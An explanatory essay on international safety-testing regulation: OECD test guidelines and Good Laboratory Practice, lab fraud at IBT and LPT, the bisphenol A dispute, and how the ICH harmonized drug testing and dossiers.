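The OECD has been revising Guidance Document 34 since 2023. Zuang (2023) argued that the document's principles still held but that its process had fallen behind the science. The revision will include templates for judging whether a method is ready for an expensive study. Developers will have to describe, for example, how consistent their own results are and what happened when another laboratory tried the method. The new guidance will also cover defined approaches and training for laboratories. The European Society of Toxicology In Vitro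 expects it to be finished in 2027 (*Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, 2026).

The OECD keeps adding non-animal methods. In 2025 it added a third part to Guideline 497, for estimating a dose from which assessors can work out a safe level of exposure. According to Unilever (2026), the United States and Britain began a feasibility study for this in 2021. A second way of estimating the dose, from a Swiss-led project, followed in 2026. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) also lists two more skin cell tests for Guideline 442D and a new guideline for ToxTracker, a cell test for damage to genes. The OECD launched an online tool for comparing guidelines and their limitations, with pilot funding from Cruelty Free International, another animal-protection group.

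## Making another country's laboratory results acceptable

A validated test method does not help if the laboratory fabricates its results. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), then the largest private toxicology laboratory in the United States, had been fabricating results for years. Governments in several countries had approved pesticides based on its reports. The United States responded with rules on how laboratories must run and record safety studies, and the OECD's MAD system relies on similar rules.

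### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

In a 1983 article, the journalist Keith Schneider reported that IBT had carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies in roughly 25 years. By one estimate, it did 35 to 40% of all toxicology tests in the United States. Its clients included nearly every major American chemical and drug maker, the Pentagon, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which later exposed it. The article appears in *Written communication from Sounding Board member* (2020), a file of correspondence at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

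One of the animal rooms was known as the Swamp. IBT had installed an automatic watering system there in 1970, and it leaked so badly that about four inches of water covered the floor. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. During one two-year feeding study with more than 200 animals, mortality in the room reached 80%.

A study like that can't show whether a chemical shortens an animal's life, because most of the animals die of something else. Staff hid the problem by replacing dead animals without recording it. A laboratory assistant later testified that his manager had also invented body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats.

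That manager, Paul Wright, had come to IBT from Monsanto. He supervised most of IBT's research on an antibacterial ingredient that Monsanto sold for soap, then returned to Monsanto. Prosecutors alleged that he pressured an IBT scientist to drop a finding that the chemical damaged rats' testicles. A jury convicted him and two other IBT managers of fraud in 1983.

In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and started looking at others. Pathologists in the United States, Canada and Sweden then audited the laboratory's work. More than 10,000 IBT studies had supported products on the American market. The auditors counted nearly 2,000 of them as primary research, mostly on 325 insecticides and herbicides, and American and Canadian scientists declared the vast majority invalid.

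When a study was invalid, nobody knew whether the pesticide was dangerous, and governments had to decide what to do with products that farmers were already using. Sweden banned eight pesticides that IBT had tested. Canada studied the data on 113, banned six and severely restricted another. In July 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency threatened to withdraw 34 from the market unless their makers supplied more data within 90 days. Canada and Sweden had in effect trusted a laboratory in Illinois that they presumably had no regular way of inspecting.

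The FDA writes that its inspections in the 1970s found safety studies at laboratories besides IBT that fell short of acceptable practice. It published its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Regulations in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. The agency backed them with regular inspections and data audits. The OECD then wrote its own GLP Principles, which follow the same approach.

### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

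Suppose a company pays a laboratory to feed a new pesticide to rats for 90 days. Under GLP, the laboratory first writes a study plan setting out the purpose of the study, the method, the doses and the dates. It appoints one scientist as study director, who signs the plan and is responsible for the whole study. If the plan changes partway through, for example to add a blood test, the director has to sign an amendment that gives the reason. The laboratory also records accidents, such as a night when the heating failed. These records make it much harder for a laboratory to decide what the study was supposed to measure after it has seen the results.

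Raw data are the original records, such as weighing sheets, instrument printouts and notes on sick animals. A technician who weighs a rat has to write down the weight at once, then initial and date the entry. If she wrote 312 grams and meant 321, she has to leave the old number legible and note why she changed it.

Quality assurance staff check that the study follows the plan and the rules. They visit while the study is running, compare the final report with the raw data, and sign a statement that lists the dates of their inspections. They report to the laboratory's management as well as to the study director, and they can't check a study they are working on themselves. This makes them independent of the study, but usually not of the laboratory, which pays their salaries and wants the client to come back.

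When the study ends, the plan, the raw data, the report and samples such as tissue slides go into an archive, so an inspector can reconstruct the study years later. The OECD principles also cover routine matters such as equipment calibration and the layout of storage areas to prevent contamination.

Under these rules, an inspector could have caught IBT by asking for the weighing records. To invent the weights today, a laboratory would have to forge dated entries by several people and make them consistent with the feed records, the record of deaths and the archived tissues. Fraud is still possible, but more people would have to take part.

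Compliance with GLP is only weak evidence that a study was good. A laboratory can pick a strain of rat that hardly reacts to the type of chemical being tested, document everything perfectly and pass its inspection. Validated Test Guidelines prevent some of these problems by specifying much of the design, but they leave the laboratory some choices.

GLP also does not stop a company from commissioning three studies and submitting only the one it likes best. Since March 2021, a separate EU rule has required companies to notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission for an application, so that EFSA can tell if one is missing.

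### Three legal acts and three conditions

The American rules protected only American regulators. If each country had written its own version and sent its own inspectors, a laboratory with clients around the world would have had to satisfy all of them. The OECD Council, on which the members' ambassadors sit, adopted three acts to avoid this.

The Council adopted the central one in 1981, a binding Decision that data from one member country "shall be accepted" in the others if the laboratory followed OECD Test Guidelines and GLP. The Council didn't make checks on GLP compliance binding until 1989, when it adopted a Decision-Recommendation that requires each country to run a programme for monitoring its laboratories and to name an authority that other countries can contact. A country with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask that authority about it. In 1997 the Council added a procedure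 that lets countries outside the OECD join.

The OECD sums up the result as three conditions for acceptance. Take an Indian laboratory that runs the 90-day rat study for a company that wants to sell its pesticide in Canada:

- The study must have followed an OECD Test Guideline and the GLP Principles.
- India's GLP monitoring programme must have inspected the laboratory.
- The OECD must have evaluated India's monitoring programme, and the programme must have passed.

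Canada has to accept the data if all three hold. Otherwise, it can choose whether to use the study.

Canada's regulators rely on the Indian inspectors, whom they trust because of the OECD's evaluation. A mistake by the inspectors therefore affects every country that accepts the data.

### Inspecting the inspectors

The OECD evaluates each national programme every ten years. Inspectors from other OECD countries visit the programme and report to the OECD's Working Party on GLP, where all the monitoring authorities meet. The Working Party discusses the findings and agrees on conclusions and recommendations. The evaluators run programmes of their own that will be evaluated in turn, so they know the work well but may be inclined to go easy on colleagues.

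Ten years is a long time between evaluations. A programme could lose its experienced staff or half its budget the year after a good evaluation, and the other countries would still have to accept data from the laboratories it inspects. The OECD may have little room to evaluate programmes more often, since there are dozens of them and each visit takes inspectors away from the laboratories they inspect at home.

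OECD membership isn't enough to get a country's data accepted. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg among the members that haven't passed an evaluation. They must accept data from countries that have passed, which don't have to accept theirs in return. A country with few or no toxicology laboratories loses very little from this apparently unfair arrangement, and it can use everybody else's studies without having to build an inspectorate.

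A country's programme may also cover only some products. Argentina's full participation applies only to industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, according to the OECD, so other countries have no duty to accept an Argentine study on a medicine. Japan divides the work among several authorities, including separate ones for pesticides, medicines and workplace chemicals. A regulator who receives a foreign study therefore has to check which authority covers that type of product, as well as which country the study came from.

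Countries outside the OECD join in stages. A provisional adherent has to accept data from countries that have passed an evaluation, but those countries don't yet have to accept its data. It becomes a full adherent once its own monitoring programme passes. Seven countries have become full adherents, most recently Thailand in September 2020. Joining in this order favours the existing participants, but it also gives a newcomer's government a reason to finish building its monitoring programme.

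China isn't on the list, although it has a very large chemical industry. Regulators elsewhere can accept a study from a Chinese laboratory, but MAD doesn't require them to.

### When a country rejects a study

The OECD has no court that could order a government to obey the 1981 Decision. It encourages companies to tell its secretariat when a study that met all three conditions has still been rejected. Companies can also use a password-protected website to describe differences in how countries apply the GLP Principles. The Working Party on GLP reviews these comments and suggests what to do, but otherwise the system relies on peer pressure.

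This probably works better than it sounds, because the officials involved meet regularly and a country that refuses others' data risks having its own refused. But the complaints may well understate the problem, because a company waiting for a government to approve its pesticide has a reason not to report that government to an international body. Repeating a cheap test, such as a skin irritation study, also costs less than a dispute.

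The parties to a dispute can also disagree about whether the data was rejected at all. A government can accept the data, as MAD requires, but give the study little weight because it finds the design unconvincing. To the company, this may look much the same as a rejection.

### How the savings estimate works

The estimate that MAD saves about EUR 207 million a year on pesticides comes from a short calculation in the OECD's 2019 report. It starts with the cost of testing the year's 11 new pesticides:

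11 × EUR 21.5 million = EUR 236.5 million

Companies pay this with or without MAD. Without it, they would also have to repeat 35% of the tests in 2.5 further regions (the average of 3.5 regional markets, less the first):

0.35 × 2.5 × EUR 236.5 million = EUR 206.9 million

The saving is directly proportional to the 35%, so each percentage point changes it by about EUR 5.9 million a year if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

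| Share of tests repeated in each further region | Saving per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | EUR 59 million |
| 20% | EUR 118 million |
| 35% (the OECD's assumption) | EUR 207 million |
| 50% | EUR 296 million |

Few of the people whose survey answers produced the 35% can have dealt with regulators before 1981, when there was no MAD.

The calculation also uses the average test's cost for every rejected test, but the long animal studies cost over a hundred times as much as the simple ones. If regulators mostly rejected cheap studies, companies would save much less than EUR 207 million, and if they mostly rejected long feeding studies, companies would save more. A better survey would include a question about which tests regulators would want repeated.

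The OECD estimated that the whole programme saved about EUR 90 million a year in 1998 and EUR 177 million in 2010, after adjusting for inflation, and EUR 309 million by 2019, net of the programme's costs. Roughly three-quarters of the growth since 2010 came from two changes to the calculation. Including biocides for the first time added EUR 61 million, and raising the number of regions for pesticides from 3 to 3.5 added about EUR 41 million. Some of the growth is real, because more countries had joined by then, but it doesn't show that the system had become better at preventing repeat tests.

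The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* now puts the saving at around EUR 410 million a year, while another page on the OECD's site still gives EUR 309 million. The calculation behind the higher figure is hard to find, so for now it's better to use the 2019 estimate, whose assumptions anyone can check.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

MAD gives GLP studies a legal advantage. A government has to accept a qualifying study from a company, but it has no such duty towards most university studies, because university laboratories seldom work under GLP. GLP is expensive, and it suits routine tests better than research in which the next step depends on the last result. Critics say regulators have come to treat GLP as a mark of scientific quality, and so give too much weight to studies that companies pay for.

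The best-known case is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans that can imitate the hormone oestrogen. By 2008 many academic studies had reported effects in rodents at low doses, for example on the prostate and on behaviour. The FDA and EFSA nevertheless relied heavily on two large industry-funded studies, one in rats and one in mice, which were carried out under GLP and found no harm at low doses.

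In 2009 John Peterson Myers and colleagues argued in the journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* that health agencies shouldn't use GLP to decide which data to rely on. They thought the two industry studies were poor at detecting the effects in question. The rat study used a strain that responds weakly to oestrogen. In the mouse study, even the untreated males had unusually heavy prostates. Myers and colleagues suspected faulty dissection, which could have hidden any effect of BPA. GLP inspectors wouldn't necessarily catch either problem, because the laboratory could have followed its plan and kept perfect records.

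Rochelle Tyl, who had led both studies, replied in the same journal later that year. She argued that academic studies are good for exploring what a chemical might do but often unsuitable for setting a safe limit. Many of them used few animals and only one or two doses, and some injected the BPA, although people mostly swallow it. Her own studies used many animals, a wide range of doses, and more than one generation. Industry scientists added in a letter that GLP was never supposed to replace scientific judgement, and that it is valuable because it lets a regulator check the raw data.

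Myers and colleagues seem to be right that GLP compliance doesn't show whether a test was sensitive enough. But Tyl's criticisms of the academic studies don't depend on GLP either. A study with eight injected mice is weak evidence about food packaging, however well its records were kept. Regulators have to judge the design of each study even when it complies with GLP.

American agencies then tried to get the two camps to work together through a programme called CLARITY-BPA. FDA scientists ran a two-year rat study under GLP, and university laboratories examined animals and tissues from the same experiment. The main study's results came out in 2018. The FDA concluded that they supported the safety of BPA's existing uses, but several of the academics saw evidence of harm at low doses, so the disagreement had not been only about record-keeping.

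EFSA changed its position in 2023, when it assessed academic studies one by one and based its new limit for BPA on an effect on immune cells in mice. The new limit was 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight a day, 20,000 times lower than the one it had set in 2015. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed with the analysis and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA in most materials that touch food, and the FDA had made no comparable change by then.

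MAD allowed all of this, since it never obliged EFSA to ignore academic work. Its effect is less direct. Regulators with little time must accept one set of studies, which arrive in a familiar form, and may use the much messier academic literature if they can find time to evaluate it.

A coalition of environmental groups made a similar complaint about the weedkiller glyphosate in March 2020, in a letter to the European Commission that EFSA later published. The coalition wrote that every industry GLP study of whether glyphosate damages genes had found no effect, while about 75% of published independent studies had found one. It thought it naive to call this a coincidence. A gap that large needs explaining, but bias in the industry studies is only one possibility. Journals prefer to publish positive results, and academics often test the finished weedkiller, with its other ingredients, instead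 of glyphosate alone.

### How later fabrication came to light

The coalition wrote because of a newer scandal, at the Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT) in Hamburg. The coalition said that LPT had replaced dead animals with live ones and relabelled tumours as inflammation for 15 years, despite inspections by the German authorities. LPT had supplied 24 of the studies for the EU's renewed approval of glyphosate in 2017. The letter gives no evidence that anyone altered those 24 studies, and its main reference for the case is a factsheet by three of the groups that signed the letter.

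The case began when an animal-rights activist took a job at LPT and filmed the conditions there. The footage came out in October 2019, and former employees then told German reporters about altered results. If the coalition is right about the 15 years, at least one of the OECD's ten-yearly evaluations of the German programme should have taken place in that time. But an evaluation could easily have missed the problem, because the visiting team looks at how the inspectors work and sees few laboratories.

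The letter describes GLP as mainly a "paper trail" system, in which nobody can trace the truth if ten rats die and the technician records three. This slightly overstates the problem, because the seven unrecorded deaths should also cause inconsistencies in the feeding records, the weight records and the dates on tissue samples. But an inspector would have to compare all those records for one study out of hundreds, and the laboratory knows which records the inspector is likely to request.

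Reviewers caught a different kind of fabrication by comparing files. In February 2024 the FDA warned makers of medical devices that it was seeing more unreliable data from outside laboratories, including many in China and India. Some of the results were copied from applications for other devices. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories. A company that had paid for one of these studies might never have noticed the copying, because it saw only its own report, while the FDA had reports from many companies. Regulators in the MAD system could make more of these comparisons if they pooled the raw data from different applications in a computer-searchable form.

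Known cases are a poor guide to how often inspections work. Newspapers don't report it when an inspector makes a sloppy laboratory improve, and some laboratories presumably stay honest because they expect a visit. Still, the LPT case suggests that regulators need ways to hear from laboratory staff, since even a junior technician may quickly learn of problems that inspectors would miss for years.

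When countries share data, they may all rely on the same bad study. After the IBT case, the US Environmental Protection Agency published a list of the pesticides it had approved using the laboratory's data, with the studies for each. In 2020, a representative of a European scientists' network asked EFSA whether it would do the same for LPT. Under MAD, every participating government that had received an LPT study would need such a list.

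The coalition wanted to go further and stop companies from choosing and directly paying the laboratories that test their products. Companies would still cover the cost, but EFSA would commission the studies from independent laboratories, which wouldn't know whose product they were testing. Laboratories would then have much less reason to please the manufacturer. However, EFSA would have to manage many studies, and it would still need inspectors, because a laboratory can save money by neglecting its animals whoever the client is. Much of what went wrong at IBT was neglect, and having the Pentagon and the FDA among its clients didn't keep it honest.

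## Writing guidelines with the industry they govern: the ICH

Drug companies, like pesticide makers, pay for the safety tests on their own products. They also help write the guidelines on which tests to run. At the ICH, the international council for medicines, company experts and regulators draft the guidelines together, but only the regulators can adopt them. The sociologist John Abraham and his co-authors argue that this arrangement has weakened safety testing. The long dispute over cancer tests in rats and mice is the best case for checking their claim.

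### Why regulators invited the companies

The ICH began in 1990 with one regulator and one industry association each from Europe, the United States and Japan. Regulators in all three regions wanted proof that a medicine was safe, effective and well made, but their detailed requirements differed, so companies repeated tests on animals and people.

The push for the ICH came mainly from the European Commission, not the drug industry, according to *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (Berman, 2011). The Commission had almost finished harmonizing the rules of its 12 member states and wanted to extend them to the United States and Japan. The three regions made up about 95% of the market for new drugs. Some companies were lukewarm. European firms that had slowly established themselves in Japan, for example, feared losing their lead over other foreign competitors.

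The World Health Organization (WHO) already had a mandate to set drug standards, but the founders considered it slow and prone to vetoes. Most of its members cared more about generic drugs than about new ones. The founders also wanted the industry as a co-sponsor, which WHO rules would not have allowed. European regulators were used to working out rules with companies, and they needed the companies' knowledge, since about 95% of drug development takes place in industry. (Governments depend on AI developers for similar reasons.)

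### The five steps

Before drafting starts, somebody has to propose a topic. The ICH's Management Committee recommends topics to the Assembly of all members, and both regulators and industry sit on the committee, according to ICH (2021). A guideline then goes through five steps:

1. An expert working group drafts a technical document. Its members come from regulators and industry, and either side can supply the rapporteur, who leads the work. Everyone in the group has to agree on the draft, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a page of training material for patients.
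2. The Assembly, including its industry members, confirms that there is enough scientific agreement to go on. The regulators alone then adopt the text as a draft guideline. RAPS, a professional association for people who work in regulation, lists these as steps 2a and 2b.
3. Regulators publish the draft in their own regions, where anyone may comment. The working group goes through the comments and revises the text. Industry experts still take part, but a regulator has to lead.
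4. The regulatory members adopt the final guideline. Industry has no vote.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home.

The Assembly rarely votes. It first tries to reach consensus, and if that fails on a guideline, only the regulators vote, according to PAHO, the regional health organization for the Americas. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, explains that observers can comment but not vote.

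So the industry's influence comes mostly from helping to propose topics and write the first draft. EFPIA, the European drug makers' association, lists the right to appoint experts to every working group as a benefit of membership. A patients' group normally gets its chance to comment at step 3, when the experts have probably settled the main questions, such as which animals to use and for how long.

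### How a guideline takes effect, and who belongs

In the EU, the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines adopts the guideline and sets a date from which it applies. In the United States, the FDA publishes it as guidance for industry, and Japan's health ministry issues it as a notification. In all three regions, a company may depart from the guideline if it can justify another approach. Few companies will want to do that while a drug is waiting for approval, so most follow the guideline.

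Until 2015 the founders ran the ICH through a steering committee. IFPMA, the international association of drug makers, provided the secretariat, and the three founding industry associations paid for it. The members then turned the ICH into an association under Swiss law, governed by an Assembly and open to more regulators and industry groups (IFPMA, 2015).

In June 2026 the ICH's members were 19 regulators and six industry associations, with no patients' organizations. Nigeria and South Africa had joined in November 2025, according to Swissmedic. Before a regulator can become a member and vote on guidelines, it must already apply at least the three on how long drugs keep, how factories make active ingredients and how researchers run clinical trials (SBE News, 2025).

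### What a guideline settles

Guideline E1, from 1994, recommends that about 1,500 people take a drug before it is approved for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year.

These numbers determine which side effects a company can rule out. If a side effect affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For instance, if none of 100 patients has a liver injury, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%.

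| People exposed | Highest plausible rate if nobody has the side effect |
|---|---|
| 100 (for one year) | 3% |
| 300 (for six months) | 1% |
| 600 (for six months) | 0.5% |
| 1,500 (in total) | 0.2% |

A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only about a 14% chance of appearing even once among 1,500 people.

The three regions had no common minimum before E1. Japan accepted safety data from 500 to 1,500 people in total, and E1 let it continue because Japan also requires companies to monitor a drug after approval. With 500 people, a company can rule out only side-effect rates above 0.6%. E1 gave companies a target to plan for but didn't make the regions' requirements identical.

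Guideline S4, from 1998, covers the long animal studies that look for damage from daily doses. American and Japanese regulators had generally wanted these to last 12 months, while European law required six. The ICH settled on six months for rodents and nine for other animals, usually dogs or monkeys. Its experts had looked at past drugs whose toxic effects appeared only after six months and concluded that nine months would be enough in most cases. The EU continued to accept six-month studies in non-rodents, and the FDA can still ask for 12 months when it has a particular concern.

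S4 shortened the tests for the United States and Japan. People who think the last months of a 12-month study were useful would consider this a lower standard. The experts' review is some evidence that little was lost, but "most cases" means they expected the shorter tests to miss something.

### The charge that harmonization served industry

In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), Abraham and Reed studied how the ICH changed its toxicology standards during the 1990s. They concluded that regulators and large drug companies had used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify the "lowering and loosening" of tests. Patients were supposed to benefit by getting innovative drugs sooner, but Abraham and Reed thought it highly implausible that weaker toxicology testing would lead to better treatment.

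Abraham and Reed's second study, *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), looked at cancer testing and found that the ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety. They also suggested that the ICH might be turning past permissive practices into future scientific standards. For example, if reviewers in one region are used to disregarding a certain kind of tumour, the ICH can make this the rule everywhere.

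Industry can influence a guideline without a vote at step 4. A working group that starts by asking which tests companies could drop will produce a different guideline from one that starts by asking which harms the current tests miss. Companies have a direct interest in the first question, and they can afford to send experts to every group. Those experts know far more than anyone else about the drugs involved.

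A separate complaint from poorer countries is that many of them follow ICH guidelines that they had no part in writing and that were designed for research companies in rich countries. A factory that makes cheap generic drugs may find the quality rules expensive to meet. Berman thinks a small membership was reasonable in 1990, when few other countries were interested in rules for new drugs, but became harder to defend as economic power shifted. The 2015 reform partly addressed this criticism, although most of the newcomers are observers.

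### What the defenders say

The ICH dropped some tests that were hard to defend. In 1991 its members agreed to abandon the LD50 test for medicines, which measures the dose that kills half the test animals, a number doctors had little use for. Repeating a clinical trial only because a second country requires slightly different paperwork is also hard to justify to the volunteers, and it delays the drug for patients in that country.

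The ICH has also added requirements, so harmonization hasn't always meant settling on the weakest standard. It adopted guideline E14 in 2005, after several drugs, including the hay fever medicine terfenadine, turned out to cause dangerous heart rhythms. Most new drugs now need a study of whether they delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats. In 1997, Japan rewrote its clinical trial rules to match the ICH's and made written consent compulsory.

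Defenders also think the ICH is productive because its working groups are mixed. A speaker at the workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013) credited the involvement of both regulators and industry, the small number of capable participants and the regulators' commitment to using the results. Regulators can also refuse to adopt a text if the industry overreaches.

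That last protection depends on whether regulators disagree with companies when it matters. The cancer tests provide two cases to check, one from the 1990s and one from after 2012.

### From two rodent species to one

A drug can take decades to cause cancer in people, so clinical trials are too short to detect it. Companies give the drug to rodents for most of their lives, usually two years, with 50 animals of each sex in each dose group. A study with three doses and a control group uses 400 animals. Quick laboratory tests can identify drugs that damage DNA, but the long studies are the main way to find those that cause cancer by other routes, such as disturbing hormones.

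By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan all wanted long studies in both rats and mice. There was therefore nothing to harmonize, as Abraham and Ballinger (2012) point out in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*. Industry and the European regulators nevertheless proposed dropping the mouse study, arguing that mouse tumours revealed little about human risk. The FDA refused. It argued that drugs that cause cancer in two species are the most likely to threaten people, and that testing in only one species cannot identify them.

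In 1997 the parties compromised by letting companies replace the two-year mouse study with a six-month study in genetically modified mice. These mice develop tumours faster because they carry an added cancer-promoting gene or lack a protective one. Nobody had yet validated them for cancer screening.

Industry ran the validation afterwards. About thirty companies provided the core funding for a programme that cost $35 million and involved 55 laboratories. All nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The programme tested 21 substances, six known to cause cancer in people and 15 not known to. Abraham and Ballinger argue that this choice reflected the companies' main worry, that the new mice would give false alarms. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have chosen different substances.

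The laboratories ran 32 tests on the six human carcinogens, using several types of mice. They correctly identified the carcinogen in 17 tests, missed it in nine and got unclear results in six. They did much better on the harmless substances, and correctly cleared every one that was harmless in both people and rodents.

A detection rate of 53% is low, but companies still had to do the two-year rat study, which could catch what the modified mice missed. A fair test of the 1997 rule would compare rats plus modified mice with rats plus ordinary mice, on the same carcinogens. Six carcinogens are also too few for a reliable estimate. However, a British government advisory committee concluded after the programme that none of the new mice could replace the long mouse study, and the European and American regulators accepted them anyway.

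Later experience with the most popular type, a mouse missing one or both copies of the tumour-suppressing gene p53, was worse. By the mid-2000s the FDA had received 17 applications with this test, and 16 of the results were negative. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both in laboratory tests for DNA damage and in long rat studies. Regulators started asking for groups of 25 animals of each sex instead of 15, to make the test more sensitive.

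Officials and companies tend to see this as regulators learning from new evidence. Abraham and Ballinger, who interviewed 53 people, see it as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to favour the interests of the companies it oversees until a crisis threatens its reputation. Both accounts fit what the regulators did in the mid-2000s, but the missed carcinogens had been visible in the validation results several years earlier, which favours Abraham and Ballinger's account. However, the FDA's refusal to give up the second species altogether shows that the capture was partial at most, as they acknowledge. They also don't identify a carcinogenic drug that reached patients because of the change.

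### Predicting the rat study

The next proposal was to skip the two-year rat study as well for some drugs. It began with old data on 182 drugs from 13 companies. Researchers picked out the drugs with no warning signs in shorter rat studies, no hormonal effects and no sign of DNA damage. Of these, 82% caused no tumours in the two-year study, and the researchers thought the tumours seen with the other 18% had doubtful relevance to people.

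This time the ICH tested the idea on new drugs before changing the guideline. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Companies had to predict the outcome of a rat study before they knew it, and state whether the study was worth doing. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States, joined partway through by regulators from Canada and Switzerland, separately assessed the same evidence without knowing the company or the drug. They later compared the predictions with the results of the completed studies. The organizers threw out one case because the company had included early results.

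That left 45 drugs. The companies thought the rat study was unnecessary for 31 of them because the drug was unlikely to cause cancer in people. At least one regulator agreed in 24 cases, but all the regulators agreed in only 12. The estimate that companies could avoid about 27% of rat studies comes from those 12 cases out of 45. That figure may not apply to drugs in general, since companies chose which drugs to submit and the organizers had particularly encouraged cases where the study seemed unnecessary.

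The table shows how the regulators' predictions turned out. When regulators disagreed about a drug, it is counted under the company's prediction, which at least one regulator shared.

| Regulators' prediction | Drugs | Tumours | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours in rats but not people | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
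| No tumours in rats or people | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The regulators were fairly good at recognizing harmless drugs but bad at predicting which tumours a rat would get. In 11 of the 12 cases where they expected tumours only in rats, at least one of the expected types did not appear, and in five cases unexpected types appeared.

The 12 drugs on which all the regulators agreed matter most, because companies would have skipped the studies of these drugs. Seven produced no tumours, two gave unclear results and three produced tumours. Among those three, a diabetes drug caused adrenal tumours, as predicted, through a mechanism that shouldn't operate at human doses. An insomnia drug caused leukaemia and thyroid tumours that nobody had predicted, but only at more than 60 times the expected human exposure.

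The third was a heart drug that the company and every regulator had expected to be harmless in rats and people. It caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the expected human exposure. The rats' uteruses had become much heavier in the six-month study, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognized this as a warning. It's still unclear whether the drug would cause cancer in women.

The ICH adopted the new approach in August 2022 as an addendum to its guideline, called S1B(R1). Companies can now argue from the weight of evidence that a two-year rat study would add nothing. Changes in the weight of reproductive organs count as a warning sign, so a company with a similar heart drug would probably have to investigate further or do the study. But the experts added this warning sign after seeing the result, and the next unexpected result may involve a different organ.

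The regulators behaved much better than in the 1990s. They collected evidence first, kept company experts out of the discussions of individual drugs, and rejected many of the companies' requests. They called the result unclear in eight cases where the tumour counts were ambiguous, seven of which the companies had called negative. People from the agencies that ran the study wrote the report, so they are judging their own work, but they published the heart drug's failure in detail.

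### A lower standard or one test fewer

A skipped test was redundant if its results would almost never have changed what regulators did, even if it would have found something. For example, a test that keeps finding a type of rat tumour is of little use if regulators have good reason to believe that the tumour can't occur in people. This was part of the old dispute over mouse tests, because European regulators dismissed many liver tumours in mice and the FDA didn't.

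To find out whether a change lowered the standard, someone would have to apply the old and new requirements to the same drugs and count the relevant dangers that only the old ones caught. The drugs should include many known carcinogens; the industry's validation of the modified mice included too few. Regulators or independent scientists should choose the drugs and decide in advance which results would have led to a warning or a refusal.

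The study of rat tests came close to this, but it was small. It found one serious miss among 12 skipped studies, or 8%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 38%. The formula behind E1 implies that regulators would need about 300 such cases without a miss to show that fewer than 1% of skipped studies would have revealed a serious danger.

Regulators will have trouble checking the predictions, because a company that skips the rat study has no result to compare them with. Cancer registries could show harm in patients, but only after decades, and it would be hard to trace the harm to one drug because many patients take several. Regulators could instead pick a random sample of the drugs that qualify for the exemption and have the two-year study done anyway. This would use some of the animals that the addendum was meant to spare, and drug companies would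 presumably object to being picked.

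## A common file for regulators: the Common Technical Document

By 2000 the ICH had harmonized many of the tests a new medicine needs, but companies still had to write up the results differently for each region. That November the ICH adopted the Common Technical Document (CTD), a standard structure for the dossier. Regulators accept the same file but make their own decisions about the medicine.

### One set of studies, three dossiers

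EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) describes what companies had to submit before the CTD. Japanese regulators wanted a summary of the technical information called the GAIYO. European regulators wanted Expert Reports and summary tables, and the FDA had its own guidance on the format and content of an application. A company applying in all three places therefore had to summarize the same six-month rat study three times, and correct any error in all three summaries.

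The EU and Japan made the CTD compulsory in July 2003, and the FDA strongly recommended it. The guideline even recommends a font, 12-point Times New Roman, and margins that let the same page print on both European and American paper. But it doesn't specify which studies a company must do, so regulators could agree on it without first settling disputes like the one over testing drugs in a second rodent species.

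### The five modules

| Module | Contents | Common to all regions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed label and other regional documents | No |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of Modules 3 to 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Quality: what the medicine contains, how the company makes it and how long it keeps | Yes, apart from one regional section |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
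| 5 | Reports of studies in people | Yes |

The guideline's diagram marks Module 1 "Not part of the CTD". Its forms depend on national law, and the label has to be in the local language and list only the uses the local regulator approves. The EU also expects a plan for managing the medicine's risks after approval, and American law requires patent information. Countries would have had to harmonize those laws before they could standardize Module 1.

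### One finding, from the rat to the overview

Suppose a company applies to sell a drug similar to the heart drug in the ICH's study of rat tests. So far, the company knows only that its own drug made rats' uteruses heavier in a six-month study.

The finding starts as a list of uterus weights, one for each female rat, in the laboratory's study report, which goes into Module 4. In Module 2, a table in section 2.6.7 reduces the study to a few lines, including the average change in uterus weight at each dose. The written summary in section 2.6.6 compares this change with results from the other animal studies and discusses, for example, whether dogs showed it too and whether it went away when dosing stopped. Section 2.4, the nonclinical overview, covers all the laboratory and animal work in about 30 pages. There the company argues either that the heavier uteruses matter for patients or that they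 don't.

A reviewer usually reads in the opposite order, starting with the overview. If the company dismisses the finding there, she can check the table, then the study report, and finally the data for individual rats, where she may see that three animals had very large uteruses, which the average doesn't show. The section numbers are the same everywhere, so reviewers in Tokyo and Washington can quickly find the same study when they discuss it.

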